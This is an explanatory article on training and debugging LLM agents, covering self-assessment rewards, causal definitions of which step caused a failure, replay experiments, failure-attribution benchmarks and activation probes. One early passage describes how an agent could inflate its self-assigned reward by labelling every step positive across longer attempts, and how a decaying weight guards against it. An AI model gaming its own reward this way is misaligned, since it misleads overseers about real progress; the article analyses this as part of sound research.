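Wang and colleagues propose letting the judge change along with the agent. In their method, Self-Guide, one model does both jobs. Before each action it writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. The agent reads the assessment before acting, and the algorithm converts the label into a reward of $+0.1$, 0 or $-0.1$. The total reward for an attempt is

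$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda(u)\sum_t r_t,$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the outcome reward, $r_t$ is the reward from the label at step $t$ and $\lambda(u)$ is a weight that depends on the training update $u$. The weight is 0 for the first 40 updates, rises to 1 by update 50, stays there until update 70 and falls back towards 0 by update 80.

Because the judge is trained on the current policy's attempts, its assessments can stay matched to the agent's current abilities. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, success rose from 32.0 percent with GRPO to 56.3 percent with the full method. An agent that wrote and read the assessments but earned no reward for them reached 49.2 percent, so most of the gain came from the advice, and the extra reward added 7.1 points. On ALFWorld, the same model improved from 72.7 to 89.8 percent, and the extra reward accounted for 8.5 points of that gain.

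Whether the extra reward helped depended on its timing. When Wang and colleagues gave it full weight from the start, the agent scored 39.7 on WebShop, almost ten points below the agent that had only the advice. An untrained judge makes poor assessments, and the policy learns from them. Keeping the reward at full weight to the end gave 53.2, about three points below the full schedule.

The agent can also raise this reward by labeling its own steps positively. If it does so for every step, a failed WebShop attempt that uses all 15 steps earns 1.5, while a success in four steps earns 1.4, including 1 for the success. GRPO's group average would cancel this gain if it were equal across attempts, but longer attempts have more steps to label. Wang and colleagues do not report that their agents learned to do this. The late reduction in weight guards against it by returning the agent to the outcome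 reward before training ends.

Training the two together makes the reward non-stationary by design. A failed attempt with ten positive labels and no negative ones earns 0 at update 40, 0.5 at update 45 and 1 at update 60, although the agent did the same thing each time. The total reward could therefore rise between updates 40 and 50 with no improvement in the agent. Plotting the environment's own success rate separately keeps an engineer from mistaking that rise for progress.

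## Can the record of a failed task show what caused the failure?

The record of a failed task shows what the agent did and saw, but identifying the cause also requires knowing what would have happened if something had been different. If an engineer blames a failed booking on the agent's choice of the cheapest fare, the log contains no run with a different fare, so the engineer has to run the task again with one or rely on knowledge from outside the log.

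### A cause is a contrast

*From Reasoning to Agentic* defines the effect of an action as a contrast between two ways of running the same task. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R^{a} - R^{a'} \mid z, \rho\right].$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $a'$ is a stated alternative, and $R^{a}$ and $R^{a'}$ are the rewards that follow each. The state $z$, taken just before the action, includes everything that affects the outcome, even if the log omits it. The procedure $\rho$ covers the rest of the run, including which policy chooses the later actions, how many steps remain and how the result is scored.

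The size of an action's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a booking succeeds 10 percent of the time after the agent chooses the cheapest fare, 90 percent after it chooses the right fare, and 30 percent on average over the fares it usually chooses. Choosing the cheapest fare lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points compared with choosing the right fare, but by only 20 compared with the agent's usual choice. Both numbers would change if a person took over after the fare choice.

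### One failed booking, three steps to blame

Suppose an agent has to book a refundable flight from Lisbon to Oslo that lands before noon. It succeeds at this task 40 percent of the time, but this attempt fails after four steps. The third column of the table gives the agent's success rate when it continues many times from just after each step. The last column gives its success rate if someone corrects the step before it continues.

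| Step | Action | Success rate afterwards | Success rate after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches without the "refundable" filter | 30% | 45% (set the filter) |
| 2 | Chooses the cheapest fare, which is non-refundable and lands at 15:00 | 10% | 90% (choose the right fare) |
| 3 | Fills in the passenger's details correctly | 10% | nothing to correct |
| 4 | Pays | 0% | 30% (return to the fare list) |

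The decisive step is step 1, the earliest step whose error led to the failure and was never repaired. Setting the filter would often not have saved the task, because the agent also tends to pick flights that land too late. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. It counts every uncorrected error that contributes to the failure, whether or not fixing that error alone would save the task. Its reasons are that errors often compound, and that people who label failures usually have no ideal replacement action and can't rerun the task from the corrected step.

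Step 2 is the earliest step whose correction would usually rescue the task. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) and *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both define the step to blame this way. When an agent acts partly at random, this definition needs a threshold for how often reruns must succeed. If one success were enough, step 1 would also qualify, because 45 percent of reruns with step 1 corrected succeed.

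The agent could still go back until it paid at step 4, so failure became inevitable only then. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call such a step the point of no return in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, and define it as the earliest step after which the success rate stays close to zero. They also divide responsibility among the steps in proportion to how much the success rate falls at each one. Here it falls by 10, 20, 0 and 10 points, for a total of 40, so the four steps' shares are 25, 50, 0 and 25 percent.

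Rerunning a failed task can make a harmless step look like a cause. If an engineer returns the agent to just before step 3 and lets it continue, it succeeds 10 percent of the time. Step 3 was correct, but the rerun also repeats step 4, where the agent gets another chance not to pay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still clearly improves the result, which here is step 4.

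The right definition depends on the engineer's goal. An engineer who wants to prevent the error would work on steps 1 and 2, and one who wants a final check would add it before step 4.

### Errors the agent nearly always makes

The fall in success rate at a step measures how much worse the agent's action was than its usual behaviour, so it can miss an error the agent usually makes. Suppose a form asks for the day before the month, and the agent writes the month first in 95 percent of runs. If everything else goes right, the success rate is 5 percent before this step and 0 after the error. The fall is only 5 points, although correcting the step would raise the success rate from 0 to nearly 100 percent.

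Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to repair real software. They restored each attempt at regular intervals, let the agent continue eight times from each point to measure how often it succeeded, and added runs where the success rate fell sharply. This took an average of 331 runs per failure. Language models had also labelled the first mistake in each attempt, but the success rate did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps tested.

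Habitual errors probably explain few of these cases, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Chance explains some of them. With 16 runs before a step and 16 after it, and success rates near one half, a real fall of 10 percentage points would show up as no fall about a third of the time. Even so, a label that sounds convincing is weak evidence that the agent's odds of success changed at that step.

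### Restoring the state and changing one action

According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, an experiment measures the contrast $\Delta$ correctly if the experimenter restores the same state $z$ before every run, takes action $a$ in some runs and $a'$ in the others, and uses the same procedure $\rho$ for everything afterwards. Both actions must be possible in that state and must mean the same thing each time. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, because only the action differs systematically between the two sets of runs. Giving paired runs the same random numbers can reduce the noise, but it doesn't change what the experiment measures.

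Comparing logged runs requires further assumptions because the agent, not an experimenter, chose the actions. Within a given state, whatever led the agent to choose one action over another must not also affect the outcome. The agent must also take each action at least some of the time in that state. A text log often leaves out part of the state, so an engineer may be unable to check either condition.

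### A hidden site version

The survey's other result is that without such assumptions, an engineer may not be able to tell from a text log even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose an airline shows version 0 of its checkout page to half its visitors and version 1 to the rest. The agent can see which version it gets, but the log keeps only the page's text, which is the same for both. The agent pays by card (action 0) on version 0 and by bank transfer (action 1) on version 1, and every booking succeeds. The engineer wants to know whether the agent should always pay by bank transfer.

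The table describes two worlds that would both produce this log, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| World | Card on version 0 | Card on version 1 | Transfer on version 0 | Transfer on version 1 | Average effect of transfer instead of card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer always works | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1 - \tfrac12 = +\tfrac12$ |
| Card always works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$ |

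The agent pays only by card on version 0 and only by transfer on version 1, and both worlds give 1 in those two columns. The logs are therefore identical in both worlds, however many bookings the agent makes this way, with half paid by card, half by transfer, and no failures. If the engineer makes the agent always pay by transfer, the success rate stays at 100 percent in one world and drops to 50 percent in the other.

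Recording the version number wouldn't be enough either, because the log would still contain no card payment on version 1 and no transfer on version 0. But the engineer could see from the log that trying one card payment on version 1 would settle the question, since it would fail under one explanation and succeed under the other.

Logs of failures have the same gap, and readers usually fill it with what they already know. If the agent typed a passport number that differs from the one in the request, an engineer can reasonably conclude that this would invalidate the booking. This conclusion depends on knowing how airlines treat passport numbers, which isn't in the log and can go out of date when a site changes.

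### Replacing the blamed step

Wang, Xie and Huo used an intervention to check labels that people had made by reading. They started with 500 attempts by coding agents and kept the 102 that had a clear task, no tests of unstated requirements, and exactly one failing test. Two experienced developers independently marked the step they blamed for each failure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed their disagreements, and a third expert helped with those they could not resolve.

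For 30 randomly chosen failures, the annotators then wrote a corrected version of the blamed step without looking at the reference solution. They kept everything before it unchanged and let the agent continue. All 30 attempts succeeded. By a standard calculation, correcting the blamed step would probably rescue more than 90 percent of similar failures.

Wang, Xie and Huo say the result supports the claim that the blamed step lies on a causal path to the failure, but caution that it does not prove the step is the only cause. The experiment also didn't test corrections to earlier steps, so it can't confirm that the labels mark the earliest step where a correction would have worked. Some corrections replaced faulty reasoning with a correct diagnosis or plan, which could have guided the agent through the remaining steps. The researchers also kept only attempts with one failing test, which excluded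 many of the failures that a single correction was least likely to repair.

They report no control runs in which the agent resumed with its original step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control and call it a placebo. They collected 62 failures from a simulated retailer's back office. For each failure, they had language models pick a step and propose one replacement action. They restored the state before that step, then ran the agent five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. They removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that it could not give the agent a plan.

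The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent then succeeded in 27.7 percent of runs. Without the placebo, a random diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of the runs.

In one of the failed tasks, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The agent failed the automatic check because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows the results of three of the proposed corrections.

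| Correction | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | $+60$ |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $-60$ |
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | $+80$ |

Correcting either step 34 or step 43 seems to make the task succeed, but the evidence for step 34 is weaker. If the action made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one at step 43 in about one in 42 experiments, and a gap at least as large as the one at step 34 in about one in 12. The original action at step 42 probably did well because the agent then wrote the email at step 43 again and sometimes got it right.

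Canale and Soulis accept that one failure can have several valid repairs. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, the failure can be repaired at either step. They argue that an operator mainly needs a correction that works, but concede that studying why agents fail also requires labels for where each failure began.

### When a correction doesn't work

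A step may still be at fault even if correcting it does not make the task succeed. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested suspected errors in systems where one agent gives instructions to others. For each suspected error, they edited an instruction or plan and reran the task from that point three times. They counted the suspicion as validated if at least two runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress.

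In 99 tests on GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants, the researchers validated 16 percent of the suspicions, partly validated 5 percent and refuted 21 percent. The other 58 percent were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, an agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article but had no command for this. After the researchers added the command and improved PDF handling, the same kind of correction solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

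Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 failures that other researchers had labelled by hand, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14, the agents made several attempts at the task within one run, each with its own possible error. There may be no single step that caused the failure in such a run.

### Two errors, each enough to cause the failure

Suppose the agent picks the wrong date at step 6 and mistypes the passport number at step 17, and either error alone would make the booking fail. If an engineer corrects one error and keeps every other action as recorded, the booking still fails. By this test, neither error has any effect, although together they fully explain the failure.

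The answer changes if the agent chooses its later actions again after a correction. When step 6 is corrected, the agent fills in the passport form again. If it mistypes the number in only 5 percent of runs, the task succeeds 95 percent of the time. If something about the form makes it mistype the number in 95 percent of runs, the task succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Correcting step 17 alone doesn't help in either case, because the date is already wrong.

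Other failures happen only when the agent makes both errors. For example, an agent might strand a traveller by choosing a tight connection and also declining free rebooking. Correcting either error would save the trip, so each appears fully responsible, and the responsibilities add up to 200 percent.

Shah divides responsibility in such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each correction adds across every possible order of corrections. If the task fails only when both errors are present, the first correction makes it succeed and the second adds nothing, so each error gets a share of one half. If either error alone is enough to cause failure, only the second correction makes the task succeed, and each error again gets one half. The shares sum to one in both cases, but the engineer can't tell from them whether to repair one error or both.

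Shah tested the method on an artificial process in which failure required two errors. The method estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step a share of about zero. Its accuracy is harder to check on real agents because the true cause isn't known in advance. In five of the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis studied, no correction from any of 13 models worked even once. Those failures may have had several independent errors, or the models may have missed a correction that would have worked.

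### What a replay has to restore

Restored-state replay returns the agent and its environment to an earlier point and continues with a different action. Canale and Soulis checked that they had restored the environment by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each observation matched exactly before they changed anything. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agents in containers, which are isolated copies of a computer system, and compared the outputs and the changed files after every step. They could rebuild only 70 of 94 attempts because the others printed values that differed from run to run, even without a network connection.

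Ordinary logs are rarely enough to replay a failed task and find the cause. Ma and colleagues found that published records of agents' messages could not support replay, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step. A replay must also have as much time left as the original run had at that point. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot control, restored failed attempts and continued each one four times to find the point of no return. Its test of early warnings excluded failures whose point of no return came after step 420 of 520, because restarts that late can fail just by running out of steps.

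The log also omits the intermediate results that the language model stores for earlier tokens and uses to choose the next one. Researchers usually try to recreate this state by feeding the text back into the model. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) tested whether that works, using models that solved school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model's two leading choices were almost equally likely, Matteson ran several continuations from each choice and estimated how much the choice affected the final answer.

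Even with the stored results kept and the same random seeds, two identical sets of runs disagreed about whether the choice helped, harmed or made no difference in 9 to 23 percent of the estimates that were not zero every time. This is the noise floor, the disagreement that remains when the experimenter changes nothing. Feeding the text back in added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Rounding caused the disagreement, as it did the mismatch between training and generating programs. All the disagreement disappeared when Matteson switched to software whose rounding does not depend on how requests are grouped.

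The errors from feeding the text back in roughly cancelled out on average, so they should do little harm to studies that average over many tokens. They matter much more when an engineer is judging a single decision in one failed run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* therefore recommends that researchers report which hidden states they restored and measure the noise floor by repeating identical runs.

### Failures that nobody can run again

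An engineer usually can't restore the state of a live booking site, since seats sell and repeating a payment charges the card again. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. The agent may also have changed. Canale and Soulis point out that companies update the models they serve, whereas anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model.

Rerunning a task under new conditions can reverse the apparent effect of a change. Suppose bookings with a tight connection succeeded 50 percent of the time on an airline's old site, and bookings with a longer connection would have succeeded 70 percent of the time. The airline then redesigns the site, and both rates fall by 30 points. An engineer who now tries the longer connection sees 40 percent success, compared with the 50 percent on record for the tight one. The longer connection looks worse, although its success rate is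 20 points higher than the tight connection's on both sites.

Testing both connections on the new site gives the right answer in this example, but only because the redesign affected them equally. If the new site rejected all tight connections, the test would show a 40-point advantage for the longer one, twice its advantage on the old site. Testing them on a saved copy of the old site would give the correct comparison, but someone would have had to save it before knowing that the booking would fail.

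## How well do people and models find the step at which a task went wrong?

When a failed task can't be rerun, someone has to look for the cause in the log. Language models can read far more logs than engineers have time for, so researchers have tested how often a model picks the same step as human annotators. The best models now match the annotators about half the time on logs of around nine steps. On logs of more than a hundred steps they usually don't, but two people reading the same long log often disagree too.

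### Blaming the right agent and the right step

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. A program assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which are short. The other 58 are much longer and come from systems that people designed by hand. Annotators marked the decisive step in each run and the agent responsible.

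The benchmark reports agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the model identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it picks exactly the marked step. Suppose a flight-search agent acts at steps 2, 5 and 9 of a booking and makes the decisive error at step 5. If the model picks step 9, its answer counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

The table compares two models from 2025 with five tested in 2026. Rafi and colleagues take the older scores from earlier work. The newer scores come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages.

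| Model | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 21.9 | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

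All five newer models have higher step accuracy than the best older one on both kinds of run, but their ranking against each other is much less certain. Zheng and colleagues don't say how many runs they tested, but every percentage they give matches a whole number of runs out of 63 short ones or 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. If so, the top score on long runs is 11 out of 28, and by a standard calculation the true rate could be from 24 to 58 percent. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run. For the top score on short runs, 33 out of 63, the true rate could be from 40 to 64 percent.

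Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at finding the step where a task went wrong. That is true of the seven small open models they tested, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and reached a step accuracy of 8 to 22 percent on short runs. But it's a strange conclusion to draw from the full set of scores, since the five commercial models in the table reached 43 to 52 percent.

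Rafi and colleagues tried to improve on direct prompting with a method called FALAT. A language model first describes how the task should be done, without seeing the intermediate steps, and then looks for steps that depart from that description. It labels how the suspicious steps relate to each other, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier error or corrects it, and drops errors that were repaired or never used. For up to three remaining candidates, it judges whether a correction would have led to the right answer, without rerunning the task. With the best of three underlying models for each run length, the method's accuracy was 46.0 percent on short runs and 29.1 percent on long ones. Both scores beat every 2025 model, but GPT-5.6 Terra has since passed them with a plain prompt.

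### Logs of more than a hundred steps

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks that include travel planning, software repair and web browsing. People marked the decisive step in every run. In the median run, 48 steps follow the decisive one, and in 28 percent of runs, more than 100 steps follow it.

In one run, several agents planned a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 73 the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights, so it listed the apartment it later recommended at $317 for the whole stay. A checking agent approved the budget, and a manager later corrected a different sum but left the $317 unchanged. Flights cost $596 and two nights cost $634, so the trip came to $1,230 before food. The annotated cause is step 73, almost 150 steps before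 the final itinerary.

Even this label is uncertain, because the automatic check failed the run for common-sense errors and never tested the budget. The price error would have broken the budget, but something else may have caused the recorded failure.

Zhang and colleagues compared five existing methods, all using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best of them, ECHO, found the marked step in 13.2 percent of runs. It combines summaries at several levels of detail with a vote among several model analysts. FALAT found the step in 2.8 percent of runs, and the researchers' own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1 percent.

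RCTA cuts the log into segments, and a language model summarises each one and lists suspicious steps. In a second request, the model combines the summaries into an outline. RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps, together with earlier instructions that one agent gave another. In a final request, the model decides whether an error was already in an instruction or first appeared when an agent carried it out. For example, if a planning agent tells a booking agent to buy the cheapest fare for a traveller who needs a refundable one, the decisive step is the instruction, even though the purchase looks like the mistake.

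Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of RCTA on a fixed sample of 200 runs. In 41 of these, the decisive error was in an instruction, and RCTA found it 51 percent of the time. Without the retrieved instructions, that figure fell to 24 percent. In 39 other runs that contained instructions but had the decisive error elsewhere, RCTA found the error 28 percent of the time with or without the retrieved instructions. Across the whole sample, removing any one part lowered accuracy, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

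RCTA retrieved material that included the marked step in 63 percent of the runs, but its final answer named that step in only 28 percent. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next. In three attempts on the same 30 logs, any two attempts picked the same step in only 50 to 57 percent of the logs.

A stronger model helps less than one might expect. On the 200-run sample, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0 percent of the marked steps when it read each log in one go with no special method, 30.0 percent with RCTA, and only 14.0 percent with FALAT. The best combination, RCTA with the model Kimi K3, found 31.5 percent.

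RCTA named the right agent in 51.1 percent of all 1,140 runs. This is much higher than its step accuracy, but only 10.8 points above the 40.3 percent it would score by always blaming the agent most often at fault in each kind of task.

### Is length the reason?

With the same model, the five existing methods scored 30 to 36 percent on Who&When and 3 to 13 percent on LongRCA Bench. Run length is a likely reason for the gap, since the median run has 10 steps in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA Bench. On runs of those lengths, a random guess would be right about 10 percent and 0.7 percent of the time, respectively.

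But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, their teams of agents and how they divide logs into steps. In the Fort Lauderdale run, for example, steps 73 to 77 are five records from a single output. Even for Who&When, Zheng and colleagues' averages (9 steps for short runs and 29 for long ones) imply about 15 steps per run overall, while Zhang and colleagues count 22.

Comparing logs of different lengths within LongRCA Bench removes some of these differences. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

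| Method | All runs | Logs of 10–63 steps | Logs of 221–728 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 7.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| One step at a time | 5.3 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| Repeated halving of the log | 3.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 27.9 | 6.1 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 34.8 | 23.6 |

Every method does worse on the longest logs than on the shortest, but the kind of task also varies with length. RCTA had its best score, 38.3 percent, on software-repair logs, which average 287 steps. It scored only 18.8 percent on travel-planning logs, which average 166 steps.

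In travel planning, RCTA did slightly better when many steps followed the error than when few did. RCTA and all the other methods did worse on the logs with the most text. The amount of text may therefore matter more than the number of steps, although logs with more text may also come from harder tasks. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to place the same errors in logs of different lengths.

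### How often two people choose the same step

Twenty-two graduate students in computer science annotated the LongRCA runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Zhang and colleagues could compare independent annotations for 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs. The two annotators blamed the same agent in 66.1 percent of pairs and chose the same step in 40.3 percent. In 38.1 percent of pairs, they chose steps more than 20 apart.

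Few of these disagreements were about exactly where one error began. Only 17 percent of the pairs who chose different steps were within five steps of each other. Pairs who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59 percent of the time. Pairs who blamed different agents were typically 42 steps apart and seem to have explained the failure differently.

Two experts settled disagreements between annotators, and a final review dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the cause of the failure remained ambiguous. But most runs in the main phase had only one usable annotation, so there was no independent second annotation to compare it with.

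Annotators could disagree because they have to choose one step, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) let them mark as many as they liked. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI read 289 failed runs for a benchmark called MP-Bench. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 percent were marked by all three, 28 percent by two, and 56 percent by only one. The experts differed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. In an example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

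People also disagree when they don't have to judge which error mattered. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to find the first false step in 18 language models' solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86 percent of the time. They agreed on the exact step 43 percent of the time and came within one step of each other 64 percent of the time. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps, unlike in LongRCA Bench.

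People can do better on selected failures. The two developers in the *TrajAudit* study agreed with each other much more often, but they worked only on failures with a clear task and exactly one failing test.

### Do low scores come from the labels or the models?

In and colleagues argue that models seem bad at finding the faulty step because benchmarks accept only one right answer. If experts can reasonably blame either step 3 or step 8, a model that picks step 8 may be marked wrong only because the annotator preferred step 3. Rafi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead treat low scores as evidence of a real limit of current methods.

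To support their argument, In and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it blamed them. They compared this with a ranking by how many experts had marked each step. Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives more credit for placing widely marked steps near the top. In its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

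where $g_i$ is the number of experts who marked the step in position $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ranking. On the short runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 and a random ranking 0.42. On the long runs, the figures were 0.58 and 0.24.

These scores are well above chance, but the measure is lenient. Suppose all three experts mark step 3 of a booking and one also marks step 8. A model that ranks step 8 first and step 3 second gets $1 + 3/\log_2 3 \approx 2.89$. The best ranking gets $3 + 1/\log_2 3 \approx 3.63$, so the model scores 0.80, although an engineer with time to check only its top-ranked step would have checked the wrong one. The main results also don't include step accuracy on the same runs, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the change of measure.

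In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues rescored the methods against the annotators' original choices, which tests more directly whether ambiguity alone explains the models' errors. If it did, a model should agree with a person about as often as another person does. For each of the 294 runs with several annotations, they picked one annotator at random, and they repeated this 10,000 times. RCTA agreed with the chosen annotator 23.5 percent of the time on average, while two annotators agreed with each other 40.3 percent of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the annotators also saw the official result of the automatic check.

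The physics study had a similar result. Eight models found the marked step in 26 percent of the faulty solutions when they didn't know the correct answer. They found it in 38 percent of the 19 solutions where the physicists' label, a separate label from a debate between two models, and the final label all matched. The models did better where the labels agreed, but they still missed most of the errors, and these 19 may have been easier to spot.

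As In and colleagues argue, scoring models against a single label makes them look worse than they are, but this doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Newer models also do much better than the near-random performance that In and colleagues attribute to earlier work. These models match the single label 43 to 52 percent of the time, while a random guess on a nine-step log is right about 11 percent of the time.

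### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, can contain information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information with linear probes. For each step in a log, they took the activations $x$ at the step's last token, rescaled them to $\hat{x}$, and computed a score

$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b.$$

The probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ were chosen on labelled training runs so that marked steps scored higher than others. On new runs, the probe picked the highest-scoring step.

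The probe beat prompting for all seven small models on both short and long runs. With Qwen 7B, the probe's step accuracy was 47.6 percent on short runs and 28.6 percent on long ones, compared with 14.3 and 7.1 percent for the best of three ways of prompting the same model.

The probes were scored against the same single labels as the prompted answers, and a probe matched nearly half of them on new short runs. That would be very unlikely if most labels were arbitrary choices among equally good steps, so arbitrary labels can't be the only cause of Qwen 7B's low score under prompting.

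Zheng and colleagues describe the difference as a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the prompted models received only instructions. A probe might learn that annotators usually blame early steps, or a particular kind of agent, without detecting the error. Zheng and colleagues report no probe that used only a step's position or the agent's name, which would have tested this. They also don't explain how they chose which layer's probe to report. Qwen 7B has 28 layers with two measuring points each, and picking the best of 56 probes on a small test set would inflate the score.

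In a second experiment, the researchers tried to get the information into the model's answer. Attention heads are the parts of a network that select which earlier text to use, and the researchers identified those that tended to focus on the marked step in training runs. On a new run, they chose a step by a vote among up to five of these heads. They then altered other heads, which strongly influence the answer, to favour that step. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy from 14.3 to 30.2 percent on short runs and from 7.1 to 10.7 percent on long ones.

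The findings come only from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The best probe scores are below the best scores of the commercial models, which answered in words. Researchers would need access to the commercial models' activations to learn whether those models have a similar gap.

### Learning without step labels

Labelling is slow. At the pace of the LongRCA annotators, labelling 100 logs once takes 50 to 67 hours. But a program can often check whether a task succeeded, so researchers have tried to find decisive steps using only that information.

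OAT, the method from Yeh and colleagues' work on the flow of success mentioned earlier, learns how successful runs usually proceed, then looks for the step at which a failed run departs from that pattern. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs for learning instead. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so a collection of them also shows what ordinary steps look like.

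The SOAP method turns each step into a vector by averaging a language model's activations over the step's tokens. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in a collection of these vectors. It then computes $q$, the average squared projection of a step's vector onto a chosen band of those directions. The step's first score is $S = 1/(q + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Decisive steps tend to project weakly onto the chosen directions and therefore score high.

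The consequences of an error can look more unusual than the error itself. Suppose the booking agent enters the wrong date at step 7, gets a page full of error messages at step 8, and writes a summary at step 9. Their first scores might be 4, 6 and 1, which would put the blame on step 8. SOAP therefore passes some of the later scores back to the steps they depend on:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

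The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much to pass back. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and step 7 gets 0.9 of step 8's attention and 0.1 of step 9's. Step 7 then gains $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5$ and ends with 9.5. Step 8 gains at most 1 from step 9 and ends with at most 7, so SOAP picks step 7, the wrong date.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP reached 47.6 percent on the short Who&When runs and 34.5 percent on the long ones, while OAT reached 16.7 and 10.1 percent. StepFinder, a classifier trained on runs with artificially inserted errors, reached 15.9 and 13.3 percent. SOAP's scores are close to those of the best commercial models, although the test runs differed. SOAP uses step labels from a fifth of each dataset, about 12 logs for the long runs, to set $\gamma$, the band of directions and the choice of layers.

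Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues warn that OAT's collection of successful runs may go out of date as agents and tasks change. OAT also needs a way to verify that those runs succeeded. If an automatic check misses a wrong date, OAT may learn to treat that wrong date as normal. SOAP doesn't need verified successes, but it also learns what ordinary steps look like from past runs. After an airline redesigns its checkout page, either method could flag a correct click on the new page as unusual. A probe or classifier trained on old labels has the same weakness.

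Engineers can replace the old runs with recent ones if they have enough recent runs. An agent that attempts ten bookings a day and succeeds 90 percent of the time produces about 126 successes and 14 failures in two weeks. SOAP used about 17 failed runs as its reference collection for the long Who&When runs. If the site changes every two weeks, the agent would not produce that many failures before the next change made them out of date. OAT could use the 126 successes, but its accuracy on the long runs was less than a third of SOAP's.

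## When a deployed agent gets worse, did the agent change or its environment?

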